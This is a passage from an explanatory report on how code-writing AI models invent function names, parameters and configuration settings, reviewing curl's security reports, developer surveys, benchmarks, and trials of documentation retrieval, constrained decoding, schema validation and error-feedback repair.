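Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's submissions as AI slop and found about 5% to be genuine vulnerabilities. Most submissions were neither. He suspected AI in many of these but couldn't tell, so models were not clearly to blame for the whole problem.

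### What changed in 2026

The curl project stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026 and also moved them to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, without the rewards, and the quality of the reports has improved greatly since then.

| Period | Reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities |
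|---|---|
| 2019 to the start of 2024 | 64 of 415 (15%) |
| First half of 2025 | about 5% |
| Early 2026, before the return to HackerOne | one in 20 or 30 (3% to 5%) |
| March and April 2026 | 15% to 16% |

In May 2025, Stenberg said that the project had yet to receive one valid security report made with AI help, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. In October 2026, Stenberg wrote that made-up reports had been practically gone since the spring, although every report of the previous few months had involved AI to some extent.

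Most of the remaining errors are errors of judgement. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes a batch of 45 supposed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service sent in November 2026. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have introduced the flaw it reported. So 41 of the 45 identified real problems, but the service had mislabelled most of these as vulnerabilities.

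It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from ending the rewards, which had attracted people hoping for easy money. In February, Stenberg's early impression was that ending them might not make much difference. In April, people from more than 25 other projects told him in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. This suggests that better tools were the main cause, since all these projects are unlikely to have changed their rewards at about the same time.

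Reporters now also often include a working demonstration of the problem, and anyone who runs it before sending it would notice if a function didn't exist.

The improvement didn't reach every project at once. In March 2026, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* described maintainers who were still receiving many AI-written reports with errors and missing details. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that some projects were getting hundreds at a time and a report could take two to eight hours to handle.

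Better reports have not reduced the workload of curl's maintainers. By May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so they could recover. Their workload now comes mainly from real problems, many of them minor, rather than invented ones.

curl is also a favourable case. Its source code is public, its documentation is extensive, and models have had decades of curl code and discussion to learn from. A tool that searches for flaws can read the code it is writing about. None of this helps much when a developer asks a chat assistant about an obscure library, so curl's experience is weak evidence that models have stopped inventing details there.

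The results from Huawei's internal project suggest that private code is probably harder still. Michael Pradel, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Communications of the ACM for *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* that fixing hallucinated code can take a developer longer than writing the code by hand, though this is his judgement and not a measurement.

### What developers report in surveys

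The largest survey is run annually by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. More than 49,000 people answered in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI*, 2025). The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

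| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of their output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | 31% | 46% |

ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) also cites an analysis by Stack Overflow in which trust fell from 40% to 29%. The level evidently depends on the counting method, but the drop is 10 or 11 points either way.

The most common complaint, reported by 66% of respondents, was about answers that are "almost right, but not quite". In addition, 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time.

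A call with one invented parameter fits the description "almost right", but so does code with a misused function, an outdated import or an ordinary bug. The survey doesn't distinguish between these, so the 66% can't be read as the share of developers who encounter invented details. The figure also counts people rather than answers, so someone who gets one "almost right" answer a month could tick the same box as someone who gets ten a day.

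Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean the tools got worse. Developers who use them more have more chances to see them fail, and some may have started out with unrealistic expectations. The respondents are also not a random sample, because frequent users of Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data notes. The 2025 answers also predate the models that led to the change at curl.

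### RubberDuckBench and the 58.3% figure

*RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on questions that developers might ask about code in front of them, and reported hallucinations in 58.3% of responses on average. This figure is much less alarming than it looks. It is also much less relevant to invented API details, so it fills less of the gap left by the surveys than it seems to.

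The benchmark has only 15 questions, five each for Java, Python and C++. The researchers took them from reviewers' comments on proposed code changes in popular public projects. Claude Opus 4.1 rephrased the comments as questions and selected those suitable for an AI assistant. Three of the researchers then checked the results, and the team kept the first five suitable questions in each language. The questions are realistic, but they are not a random sample of what developers ask, and none come from obscure projects.

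Each model answered every question three times. Three researchers graded the answers by hand, using detailed scoring guides that each took about 12 hours to prepare. The grading is the study's main strength. The researchers agreed almost perfectly, while language models used as graders were noticeably less reliable.

Mohammed and colleagues count any "incorrect or fabricated information" as a hallucination, so their published rate doesn't separate references to things that don't exist from other factual errors. For example, one question is whether it matters if a C++ program looks up an entry with `at` or with square brackets. Both exist, but the program can use only `at` there, because square brackets could add a new entry and the surrounding function isn't allowed to change anything. An answer that there is no difference is a factual error, but it doesn't contain an invented name.

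The differences between models are also rough, because with only 15 questions, a single question changes a model's rate by almost 7 percentage points. Grok 4 had the lowest rate, hallucinating on 6 questions, while OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on 10. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 hallucinated on only 7 each, but they scored lower overall because they left out more of what a good answer needed.

The models scored 63.7% on questions about how library code behaves and 55.0% on questions about the project's own code. This gap is consistent with models knowing widely used libraries better than the code of any one project. But there were only five library questions and four project questions, so one unusually hard question could account for it.

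## Trials of giving the model documentation

If models invent names because they have seen too few real ones, showing them the real name when they need it might help. In documentation retrieval, a program finds relevant documentation and places it in the model's input before the model answers. Jain and colleagues tried this on CloudAPIBench, their benchmark of AWS and Azure calls. They sorted the functions by API frequency, so their results show where documentation helps and where it does harm.

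### From a draft call to a second answer

Their method has four steps:

1. The model reads the unfinished program and drafts a call, which may be wrong.
2. A search program takes the API-related words from the draft and looks for similar names in an index of AWS and Azure functions.
3. It inserts the documentation of the closest match above the program.
4. The model completes the program again.

The draft is useful even when wrong, because an invented name often shares words with the real one. For example, CodeGemma-7B's invented `get_latest_upgrade_details` shares "get" and "upgrade" with `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

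In one task, the model has to delete several stored files from Azure. The inserted text, slightly shortened here, looks like this:

```
function: delete_blobs (ContainerClient)
required: blobs
optional: delete_snapshots, if_modified_since, ...
```

To find out how much text the model needs, the researchers first made sure the search would return the right page. The table shows the results for StarCoder2-3B.

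| Text inserted | Average tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.80% |
| Name only | 36 | 52.73% |
| Description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Specification (name and arguments) | 53 | 86.82% |
| Description and specification | 95 | 87.14% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

A name or a description alone added about 11 points, presumably because the model still had to guess the arguments. The full documentation was 13 times as long as the specification but added less than 2 points over it. The test may understate the benefit of descriptions, because it checks whether the arguments fit the signature, while a description mostly helps the model choose the right values.

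### When the search finds the wrong page

Real searches sometimes return the wrong page, so the researchers also built a search whose accuracy they could set. The table shows GPT-4o's valid calls when this search returned one page, which was the correct one half the time.

| | High frequency | Medium | Low | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| A page for every call | 54.63% | 53.33% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
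| A page only in case of doubt | 94.15% | 82.00% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

When given a documentation page for every call, GPT-4o gained 9 points on rare functions and lost 39 on common ones. Its score was near 50% in all three groups, which is about how often the page was the right one. GPT-4o apparently used whatever function it was shown, even where it would have chosen correctly without the page. StarCoder2-15B, a much weaker model, lost only 19 points on common functions. A bad search may therefore do more harm to a model that follows its input closely.

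An irrelevant page does harm because a function's name placed just above the call makes the model more likely to write that name. The wrong page is also likely to describe a similar function. A search for `delete_blobs` might return the page for `delete_blob`, which deletes a single file. The set-up probably made the problem worse, because the inserted text began with an instruction to use it as a reference, and the researchers had told the chat models to write only the call, so GPT-4o could not add a note that the page looked wrong.

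For StarCoder2-3B, the search had to return the right page more than 80% of the time before the model did as well on common functions as it had without documentation. On rare functions, documentation helped even when the search was poor. Giving the model two or more pages recovered part of the loss on common functions, perhaps because it is less likely to take a page as the answer when there are others to choose from.

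A search can also return text that resembles the task but lacks the definition the model needs. When CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact` instead of `willReact`, the search had supplied similar code from the project but not the class that defines the method. In the same study, Chen and colleagues got better results by inserting project files at random than by searching for similar code.

Older models were poor at recognising when documentation did not answer a request. In *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave three models 1,016 requests, each with three API descriptions, and asked whether the descriptions were enough to fulfil all of the request, part of it or none. The models were right 31% to 37% of the time, which is about chance. Further training raised the best score to 46.7%, still below the 48% that always answering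 "none" would have scored. The models were GPT-3.5 and two small open models, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Looking things up only in case of doubt

To limit this damage, Jain and colleagues fetched a page only if the drafted function was missing from the index or its confidence score was below 0.8. The last row of the GPT-4o table shows the results with this rule.

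The rule's index check catches invented names that the model produced confidently, but it misses drafts that call a real function wrongly or call the wrong real function. The confidence check catches some of these. With the index check alone, StarCoder2-3B kept its score on common functions but reached only 35.96% on rare ones, compared with 46.07% when it was given a documentation page every time.

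Under the combined rule, GPT-4o did better on rare functions than when it received a documentation page every time, probably because it kept the rare calls it had already drafted correctly. About 135 lookups for rare functions produced a net gain of 45 valid calls, even though only about half of them returned the right page.

All five models tested with the rule scored highest overall with it. However, CodeGemma-7B did slightly worse on rare functions than when it was given a documentation page every time, and DeepSeekCoder-33B lost 3 points on common ones.

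The rule needs a complete, current list of functions and access to token probabilities, and drafting every call first makes the model slower. Both checks look only at the function's name, so the program would probably fetch no documentation for `json.dumps(data, sort_values=True)`, which calls a real function with an invented parameter.

### Terraform schemas in the prompt

A schema lists every argument, so it should help most where models invent or misplace arguments. Nekrasov and colleagues tested this on the Terraform tasks from their audit, in which Terraform had rejected most of the files GPT-4o generated.

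The first version cut the provider's documentation into pieces and gave the model the five most similar to the request. The second used the same search only to identify the relevant resources, then gave the model a structured record of each one, with its required arguments and their types, optional arguments, required blocks and an example. Later versions added more to these records.

| Text supplied | Tokens in prompt | Files Terraform accepted | Accepted files that met the task | Overall success |
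|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 175 | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| Five pieces of documentation | 1,432 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% |
| Schema records | 1,462 | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Records with the best-matching optional settings | 2,319 | 84.2% | 74.0% | 62.4% |
| The same, matched through model-written descriptions | 2,418 | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% |
| The same, plus linked resources | 3,517 | 80.3% | 75.2% | 60.4% |

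The paper's abstract reports a technical validation rate of 75.3%, meaning the share of files that Terraform accepts. In the detailed results, however, 75.3% is the share of accepted files that met the task, and the acceptance rate reached 84.2%.

The first two kinds of text were almost equally long, so the gain from schema records came from their structure. Errors where a file contained something the schema doesn't allow fell from 502 without documentation to 136 with the pieces and 61 with the records. Some of the errors avoided were probably misplaced arguments, since a record also shows which block an argument belongs in.

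Part of the next gain came from documenting optional settings more fully. The first records named optional blocks without listing their contents, so GPT-4o could add the block `secondary_artifacts` but leave out `artifact_identifier`, which that block requires. The improved records included these details for the settings that best matched the request.

The search still missed some of the resources needed. In ten failed files that the researchers read, these misses caused 70% of the errors of this kind. Their collection covered only 199 of the AWS provider's resource types, so a search across all the types would probably miss more.

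Terraform accepted more than twice as many files, but the share of accepted files that did what the user asked stayed between 73% and 75%. A schema lists the permitted settings, but not which of them the user wants or which other resources the system needs to work. Many of the remaining failures were incomplete combinations of resources or unsuitable operating values.

However, the plateau arises partly because the percentages cover different sets of tasks. Terraform accepted 170 files without documentation, probably for the easier tasks, and 380 with the best method, so the later percentages include harder tasks. On the 134 tasks where Terraform accepted GPT-4o's file both without documentation and with the five pieces, the files met the task's requirements significantly more often with the pieces. The schema records brought no clear improvement in the same kind of comparison. A model may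 therefore learn more about what a setting is for from prose and examples than from a list of arguments.

### Real parameters that nobody asked for

Documentation can lead a model to add unnecessary parameters instead of invented ones. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) studied calls to web services, where a program sends a request to an address with the right parameters. The 395 main tasks covered Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The search used complete descriptions of single operations, because a parameter's description is useless without the operation it belongs to. It ranked the right operation first in 75.7% of cases and among the first five in 95.2%.

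Documentation more than doubled the average share of correct requests when the models had to write the whole request, but lowered that share by 3% in relative terms when the researchers had already filled in the address. Correctness hardly changed on a second set of tasks, drawn from real GitHub projects.

Models invented details less often on both sets of tasks, but those that saw the full list of permitted parameters tended to use more of them than the task required. For example, if a photo service accepts an optional `count`, a model asked for recent photos with a certain tag might add `count: 20` and cut off the results. A check against the schema would not catch this, because the call is valid.

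### New documentation for a changed library

Correcting a model with documentation is harder when the model has learned an older version of an API. The fast-changing frameworks from the import audit, such as LangChain, are a good test of this. Majdoub and colleagues built a pipeline for these frameworks. A model first lists the libraries a task needs. A program then searches the web for the libraries' official documentation and extracts import lines and short examples, which the model must follow. Other components compile the code, install missing packages, compare the result with the documentation and send errors back for another attempt.

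Over 300 tasks, the pipeline reduced library errors by 38.1% for GPT-5 and by up to 54.6% for the other models. The table shows the number of errors before and after.

| Model | All library errors | Invented | Wrong path or deprecated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 168 → 104 | 28 → 11 | 84 → 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 196 → 114 | 31 → 13 | 110 → 68 |
| Qwen3 | 212 → 122 | 37 → 18 | 116 → 71 |
| Mistral | 302 → 137 | 20 → 13 | 191 → 78 |
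| Llama 3 | 339 → 176 | 48 → 21 | 194 → 95 |

For every model except Mistral, inventions fell more steeply than wrong paths and deprecated imports. The gap was largest for GPT-5, whose inventions fell by 61% and whose wrong paths and deprecated imports fell by 26%. One possible reason is that when a model has never learned a name, nothing it has learned conflicts with the documentation, whereas an old import it has seen thousands of times does.

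The comparison favors the pipeline because the baseline was a single answer with no checks or second attempt. A trial with DeepSeek-V3 better separates the effect of documentation from that of the pipeline's other steps. Direct answering produced 196 errors. The pipeline produced 177 without documentation retrieval and 114 with it, so most of the improvement depended on the documentation.

The share of "correct" files also rose, from 81% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 77% for Llama 3. This measure is weak because a file counts as correct if it compiles. Python would compile a file that imports the invented `OpenAIGym`, since it looks for the name only when the import runs.

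Models often write code that does not work even when given documentation known to be correct. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries and asked 11 models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, for an example of each changed function. The models had finished training before the changes were made. When the models were given only a short note about the change, 42.55% of the examples that adopted the change ran. With the full documentation, 66.36% did. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or a review of the code raised the rate by a further 11%.

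The researchers' explanation, a conflict between the documentation and what the model remembers, accounts for only some of the failures. When models did not adopt the change at all, they used the old API in 16.4% of failures and left the function out in 42.1%. When they adopted the change but the code did not run, 26.6% of failures involved wrong parameters. Most of the models were small or old, and current ones probably follow documentation more reliably.

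### What coding agents look up

In these trials, a program fetched the documentation, but a coding agent can decide for itself what to look up. It can search the web, read an installed library's source code or query a documentation server. Source code has the advantage of matching the installed version exactly.

Agents seem to use code more than documentation, at least among the files they have at hand. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analysed 557 real sessions developers had shared, most of them with Claude Code. Only 3.2% of the recorded events (3,033) involved documentation. Of these, 60.5% involved instructions written for agents or the agents' own notes, and 1.3% involved API references.

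After a failed test or build, or a tool error, the agents' most common first step was to read code (31% of cases). They tried the same thing again in 20% of cases and turned to documentation in 5.4%. They were less likely than usual to run a test soon after reading documentation, and the researchers saw no agent explicitly check its code against the documentation.

This is good evidence of what agents do inside a project's files, but the logs did not show web pages opened in a browser or documentation written inside source files. "Reading code" could mean the project's own code or a library's. The study also did not count invented details, so it cannot show whether agents that read more invented fewer.

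Web search does not reliably prevent invented names either, since agents in the agent skills study could search and still invented many.

A documentation server instead looks names up in a fixed collection. Agents usually connect to one through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to outside tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven agent systems and found that eight support MCP, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The developers of another, Pi, reject MCP and use command-line tools with short guides.

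*Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) describes a server for a single library, `docplex.cp`, which solves scheduling problems. Each function has its own entry under a fixed identifier, and the entry for `solve` is about 535 tokens long. The same query always returns the same result, so any difference between two runs comes from the model. Each reply ends with the next step the agent has to take.

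Context7 is a more general service that fetches current documentation while a model writes code. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares code written with and without it. In one case, the model without Context7 left the prefix `bedrock/` off the name of another model it had to call. The researchers blame such failures on APIs that change faster than models are retrained. A lookup can supply small, arbitrary details like the missing prefix, but one case doesn't show how often the service helps.

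Even less evidence supports llms.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that language models should read. Gao and Chen write that advice to publish one rests on intuition about how agents ought to behave. They could not tell from their own logs whether agents read such files on the web.

### Whether extra text still misleads current models

Nobody seems to have repeated the CloudAPIBench trial, which deliberately gave the model the wrong pages, on a model from 2026. GPT-4o's 39-point loss is therefore a poor estimate for current models, which may be better at ignoring an irrelevant page and can often fetch another. Newer studies test whether extra text can still do harm, but most of that text is relevant.

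In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), agents had to fix reported problems in existing projects. All had the source code, and some also received a description of the file they needed to change. No kind of added text helped agents solve more than one extra task in any comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9 of 15 tasks with the problem report alone, 8 with a description of about 80 words and 4 with a full-length one. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 of 58 without a description and 29 with a short one.

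These samples are small, so a difference of a few tasks could be chance. Still, the results show no sign that current models benefit from text that repeats what they can already read, and long descriptions did worst in every trial that included them. Several of the comparisons also used Django, a very popular framework that the models have learned well.

Giving a model documentation should help more when the project has little already. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested this with overview files that a language model had written for coding agents. In projects with normal documentation, the overviews were mostly redundant. When the researchers deleted all the other documentation and example code, the same overviews helped. Many less popular projects have little documentation or example code to begin with, which may be why some developers report good results from such files.

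## Trials of automatic checks, and a checking procedure

Documentation makes invented names rarer, but a model can still misread it or fail to use it. An automatic check compares the names in an answer with a list of real names. Some checks run while the model is writing, and others run after it finishes.

### Blocking tokens during generation

In constrained decoding, a program checks each token before it enters the answer and blocks any that a grammar, type system or schema forbids. The model stays the same.

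Suppose a developer wants JSON entries ordered by value, and the model has written `json.dumps(data, sort_`. The checker allows only the nine documented options of `json.dumps`. The probabilities here are made up:

| Next piece | Model's probability | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| `values` | 0.70 | 0 |
| `keys` | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| `order` | 0.06 | 0 |
| `by` | 0.04 | 0 |

After `sort_`, the model gives `values` the highest probability, but no documented option starts with `sort_values`, so the checker sets that probability to zero. It does the same for `order` and `by`, which leaves only `keys`, and the model writes `sort_keys`.

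Constrained decoding guarantees only that a name is permitted, so the name can still be the wrong one. Here, the program runs but puts the entries in the wrong order. Without the check, the invented name would have caused an error at this line, and the developer would have learned that the option doesn't exist.

An ordinary compiler or validator can't do this job, because it checks finished text and would reject `sort_` as incomplete. The checker has to work out whether the unfinished text can still become valid, which can be slow. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) saves time by checking only the token the model picks and having the model pick again if that token fails. With Gemma 2 2B, the first pick passed 99.4% of the time. Checking every token in the vocabulary at every step, as earlier systems did, was so slow that the model finished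 none of the test programs within five minutes.

### Trials with web services

The 395 web service tasks in the documentation trials come from WAPIIBench, a benchmark that Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* to test what models know without help. In one task, the model must create a Google calendar named "Example Calendar" in the Los Angeles time zone. It has to supply the web address, the method (such as GET for reading data or POST for sending it) and the parameters. The test software intercepts the request before it leaves the computer and compares it with the expected request and the service's official specification.

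GPT-4o got 60% of the requests right, and the best open model, Code Llama 70B, got 30%. When the researchers filled in the address and method, the scores rose to 77% and 40%. Among open models that produced working code, 14% to 39% of the addresses did not exist. With the address filled in, 6% to 31% of the parameters were not permitted.

In the 2026 follow-up, Maninger and colleagues tested constrained decoding on the same tasks. A program turns each service's specification into rules that limit what the model can write. Once the model has written a method, it can choose only addresses that accept that method. The address then determines the permitted parameters, and each parameter determines the type of its value. The rules also stop the model from closing a request while a required parameter is missing.

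The table shows averages for the open models. The technique requires control over how the software picks tokens, so the researchers could not use it on GPT-4o.

| | Whole request | Parameters only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, without constraints | 13% | 26% |
| Correct, with constraints | 28% | 57% |
| Invented details, without constraints | 31% | 39% |
| Invented details, with constraints | 0% | 0% |

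The constraints removed every invented address and parameter, and correct answers roughly doubled, but 72% of complete requests were still wrong. A model could choose a real address that does something else, leave out an optional parameter that the task needed, or give a wrong value.

The paper reports average gains of 209% and 143%, but the averages in its table rose by about 115% and 119%. The larger figures probably come from averaging each model's relative gain, so that a weak model going from 3% to 9% counts as a gain of 200%. The averages also leave out models that produced no working code, and several of those were included again once constraints enabled them to produce some.

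The absolute scores depend a lot on the set-up, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. GPT-4o scored 77% on the parameter tasks in the first study but 59% in the second, after the researchers adjusted the prompt and the test software.

Constraints also had drawbacks. Among models that could already produce working code, the share of whole requests that ran fell from 92% to 81%, possibly because the constraints pushed models away from wording they had learned well. Generation slowed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. The slowdown is the lesser problem, since the prototype was unoptimised and other systems run with almost no delay.

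Without the constraints, the models did much better on 28 tasks taken from real GitHub projects, getting 47% of whole requests right. These tasks mostly involve common uses of popular services. The constraints again eliminated inventions, but 6 of 23 models gave fewer correct answers with them.

Adding documentation to the constraints produced the highest scores, 67% for whole requests and 73% for parameters, each from the best model for that task. But it lowered the average score for parameters by 14% in relative terms, because the models again used optional parameters that nobody had asked for.

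A constraint can enforce only what the specification states in machine-readable form. Google Calendar's `maxResults` has a maximum of 250, but the specification gives this limit only in a text description, so a constrained model could still write 1,000. The allowed values of Docker's `restart` are also missing from the machine-readable part of the *Compose Specification*, so rules built from it would accept the invalid value `on-crash`.

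### Constraints from a type system

Mündler and colleagues built their rules from types instead of a service's specification. They used TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks what kind of value each variable and function accepts. In one exercise, CodeLlama 34B had stored a number in `num` and begun the call `parseInt(num`. It continued with `, 10)`, which does not compile because `parseInt` requires text. The checker blocked this ending and searched for ways to turn a number into text. The model then used one of them, `.toString()`.

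The trial covered six open models on TypeScript versions of two sets of short exercises. Compilation errors fell by about three-quarters on one set and by just over half on the other. Rules that covered only grammar would have removed less than a tenth of the errors, because most were type errors. Generation took 39% to 52% longer.

The number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms, partly because most of the programs already compiled. On the first set, the six models wrote 3,816 programs, of which 292 (about 8%) failed to compile, so even a perfect check could have fixed only those.

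These exercises use TypeScript's common built-in functions, which the models handle well. An obscure library would probably cause many more type errors, so constraints might help more there, provided the library declares its types. Mündler and colleagues did not test this. Their results also mix constrained and unconstrained output, because their checker supports only part of TypeScript. They kept every unconstrained program that compiled and used the checker only to regenerate the rest.

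### Checks on finished code

Most developers can't control how a model picks its tokens, but anyone can check the result. The common checks differ in what they can detect:

| Check | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Packages that don't exist | Malicious packages, and real ones that do something else |
| Compiler or type checker | Unknown functions and parameters, if the library declares its types | Calls that accept anything |
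| Schema validation | Unknown keys and values of the wrong type, if the schema forbids them | Rules written only in prose |
| Dry run | Whatever the receiving system would reject | Faults that appear only when the system starts |
| Execution | Errors on the lines that run | Seldom-used lines and ignored settings |

In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six models to write configuration files for CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform, in 153 tasks. They put each file through a format check, a schema check and then a real deployment in an isolated AWS account. Of the files that passed the first two checks, 42.7% failed to deploy.

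The most common error, at about 15% of the total, was a missing value for something like a network or a login key, which the models seem to have left for the user to fill in. A schema check can't detect this error, because the file is valid once someone supplies the value. The second most common, at 6.44%, was a property that the schema did not allow. The researchers attribute these errors both to invented properties and to real ones taken from other AWS services.

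Some tools also repair the faults they find, which adds a risk. Ghorab and colleagues combined models' repairs of Kubernetes files with a program that enforces the official schemas, and the share of faults corrected rose from 89.06% to 98.50%. The program fills in missing required fields with default values, converts values of the wrong type and deletes sections the schema does not allow. If a model has invented a setting, deleting it makes the file valid, but the user still doesn't get the behavior the setting was supposed to provide. The study would count such a file as a success, because it tested only for validity and known misconfigurations.

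### Willison's case for running the code

Willison (2025) argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* that developers worry too much about invented methods, because running the code produces an error that they can fix or paste back into the model. Agents that run their own code often fix such errors without being asked. Willison argues that the real danger in code is a mistake that runs without an error, and that invented claims in ordinary prose are worse than invented methods because no interpreter rejects them.

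The argument is largely right for function names. In the test of impossible requests by Dasu and colleagues, close to half of the ungrounded answers could run without an error, but those answers had false claims in their comments or explanations, not wrong names. The `sort_keys` example also supports the argument, since the valid call does more harm than the invented one would have.

However, the argument depends on three conditions. The faulty line has to run, and Willison also warns about branches that rarely run. The code has to be safe to run, which it isn't if it first installs a package that an attacker has registered under an invented name. The error also has to lead to a correct fix, which is harder for an obscure library because the model may replace one invented name with another.

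Willison suggests that developers who see many invented details try a different model, paste in a few dozen lines of example code, or choose libraries that have been around for a while. The last suggestion fits the evidence on API frequency, but it doesn't help someone who has to use an obscure library.

The most serious exception is a setting that the program ignores. The program then runs without error and appears to work.

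### Settings that programs ignore

In Kubernetes, the setting `replicas` determines how many copies of a program run. According to the announcement of version 1.27 (Kubernetes, 2023), if someone mistyped this setting as `replica: 1000` before version 1.8, the system ignored the unknown name and went back to the default of one copy, which could cause an outage. A model that invents a plausible name for a setting can cause the same kind of failure.

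Current versions are stricter, but the level of checking depends on how the file is submitted. According to the Kubernetes API documentation, the server has three levels. `Ignore` silently drops unknown fields, `Warn` drops them with a warning, and `Strict` rejects the request. The server defaults to `Warn`, while `kubectl`, the standard command-line tool, uses `Strict`. A file that fails when a developer submits it with `kubectl` might therefore be accepted when another program submits it, and the warning may go unread in a log.

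| Format or tool | What happens to an unknown name |
|---|---|
| Terraform | Terraform rejects the file |
| Kubernetes, through `kubectl` | The server rejects the request |
| Kubernetes, server default | The server drops the field and sends a warning |
| JSON Schema with `additionalProperties: false` | The validator rejects the file |
| JSON Schema without that line | The validator usually accepts the file |
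| Spring Boot, default binding | The program ignores the property |
| Python function with a catch-all | The function accepts it, and its code determines the rest |

JSON Schema, a common language for writing schemas, allows extra keys unless the schema's author forbids them. An invented property can therefore pass validation, so the developer has to know whether the schema forbids unknown keys at that place in the file before relying on the result.

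Spring Boot is a framework for Java applications that reads many settings from a properties file and copies them into the fields of a Java class. According to Spring's *Annotation Interface ConfigurationProperties*, the framework by default ignores a property that matches no field, but not a value of the wrong type for a field that exists. In an example from the tutorial site Reflectoring, an application starts normally with the line `myapp.mail.unknown-property=foo` in its properties file. Setting `ignoreUnknownFields` to `false` makes startup fail instead. Each class has its own setting, so developers can change it more easily in their own code than in a library's.

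Some programs accept unknown names deliberately, because several programs may share one file, or an older version may have to read a file written for a newer one. To the developer, an invented name still looks the same as a working one.

Ordinary code can ignore names too. This made-up Python function has a catch-all but, unlike `json.dumps`, does not pass the extra options on to anything that would reject them:

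```
def connect(host, **options):
    timeout = options.get("timeout", 30)
    ...

connect("db1", time_limit=5)
```

The call raises no error, and the time limit stays at 30 seconds. A well-known real example in JavaScript is browsers' built-in `fetch` function, which requests data from a web address. It has no `timeout` option, but `fetch(url, {timeout: 5000})` runs anyway, and the request can take much longer than five seconds. An older version of the separate library `node-fetch` had that option, so a model could easily have learned it from real code.

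### Asking the model to check itself

The easiest check is to ask the model whether it is sure. This works poorly for rare names, because the model has no new information when it is asked again. When researchers asked seven models whether particular agent skills existed, the models did no better than chance. Asking a different model helps only partly, because models from different companies sometimes invent the same names.

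Dasu and colleagues suggest a more limited use of the model's own judgement, holding back an answer when the model's output includes a warning that something may not exist. In their test, a tool that acted on every stated doubt would have stopped about a fifth of the ungrounded answers.

Models do much better when they receive a tool's error messages. In the CloudFormation study, about 25% of files on average deployed on the first attempt. After Zhang and colleagues sent errors back to the models, about 75% deployed within 15 attempts, and Claude 3.5 reached 95.5%.

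Full error messages helped the models more than vague ones. The models first got a vague notice, such as that the file contained syntax errors, which raised their success rate by 5 to 18 percentage points. The full error messages that followed raised it by another 28 to 51 points. The comparison slightly favors full messages, because the models had four attempts at each stage with them and only two with vague ones. Still, a full message can name the rejected property, which the model would otherwise have to guess.

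Keeping the earlier attempts in the conversation also helps. When Claude 3.5 received only the latest file and error, it often brought back mistakes it had already fixed, and it needed an average of 5.4 attempts instead of 4.6.

Weak models make poor use of even good error messages. Mündler and colleagues gave their six models the 292 programs from the first set of exercises that had failed to compile, along with the compiler's errors. Gemma 2 2B got about a third of them to compile, and Qwen2.5 32B got 88%. But only 65% of Qwen's repaired programs passed their tests, so many programs that compiled still didn't work.

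The same gap appears in the CloudFormation study. An expert listed the resources and settings required for 51 of the tasks, and only 25.2% of the final files contained all of them. Some of the other files may have been reasonable interpretations of a loosely worded request. The figure is still a reason to check what a model changed when it fixed an error, because it may have removed the setting the user wanted.

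These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones probably need fewer attempts, but even a better model can't respond to an error that the program never reports.

### A procedure in order of cost

A developer can check an unfamiliar function or setting with four questions, starting with the cheapest:

1. Does the name exist in the installed version?
2. Does it accept this argument, or is this key allowed in this place?
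3. Is this value permitted?
4. Does the setting change what the program does?

The developer should check any new package the code needs before installing it, because a registry entry proves only that somebody registered the name. The install command in the library's own documentation is a better guide. If a package is only a few days old and has no link to a known project, that is a reason not to install it.

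For Python code, the installed library can answer the first question and often the second:

```
python -c "import json; print(hasattr(json, 'dumps_sorted'))"
python -c "import inspect, json; print(inspect.signature(json.dumps))"
```

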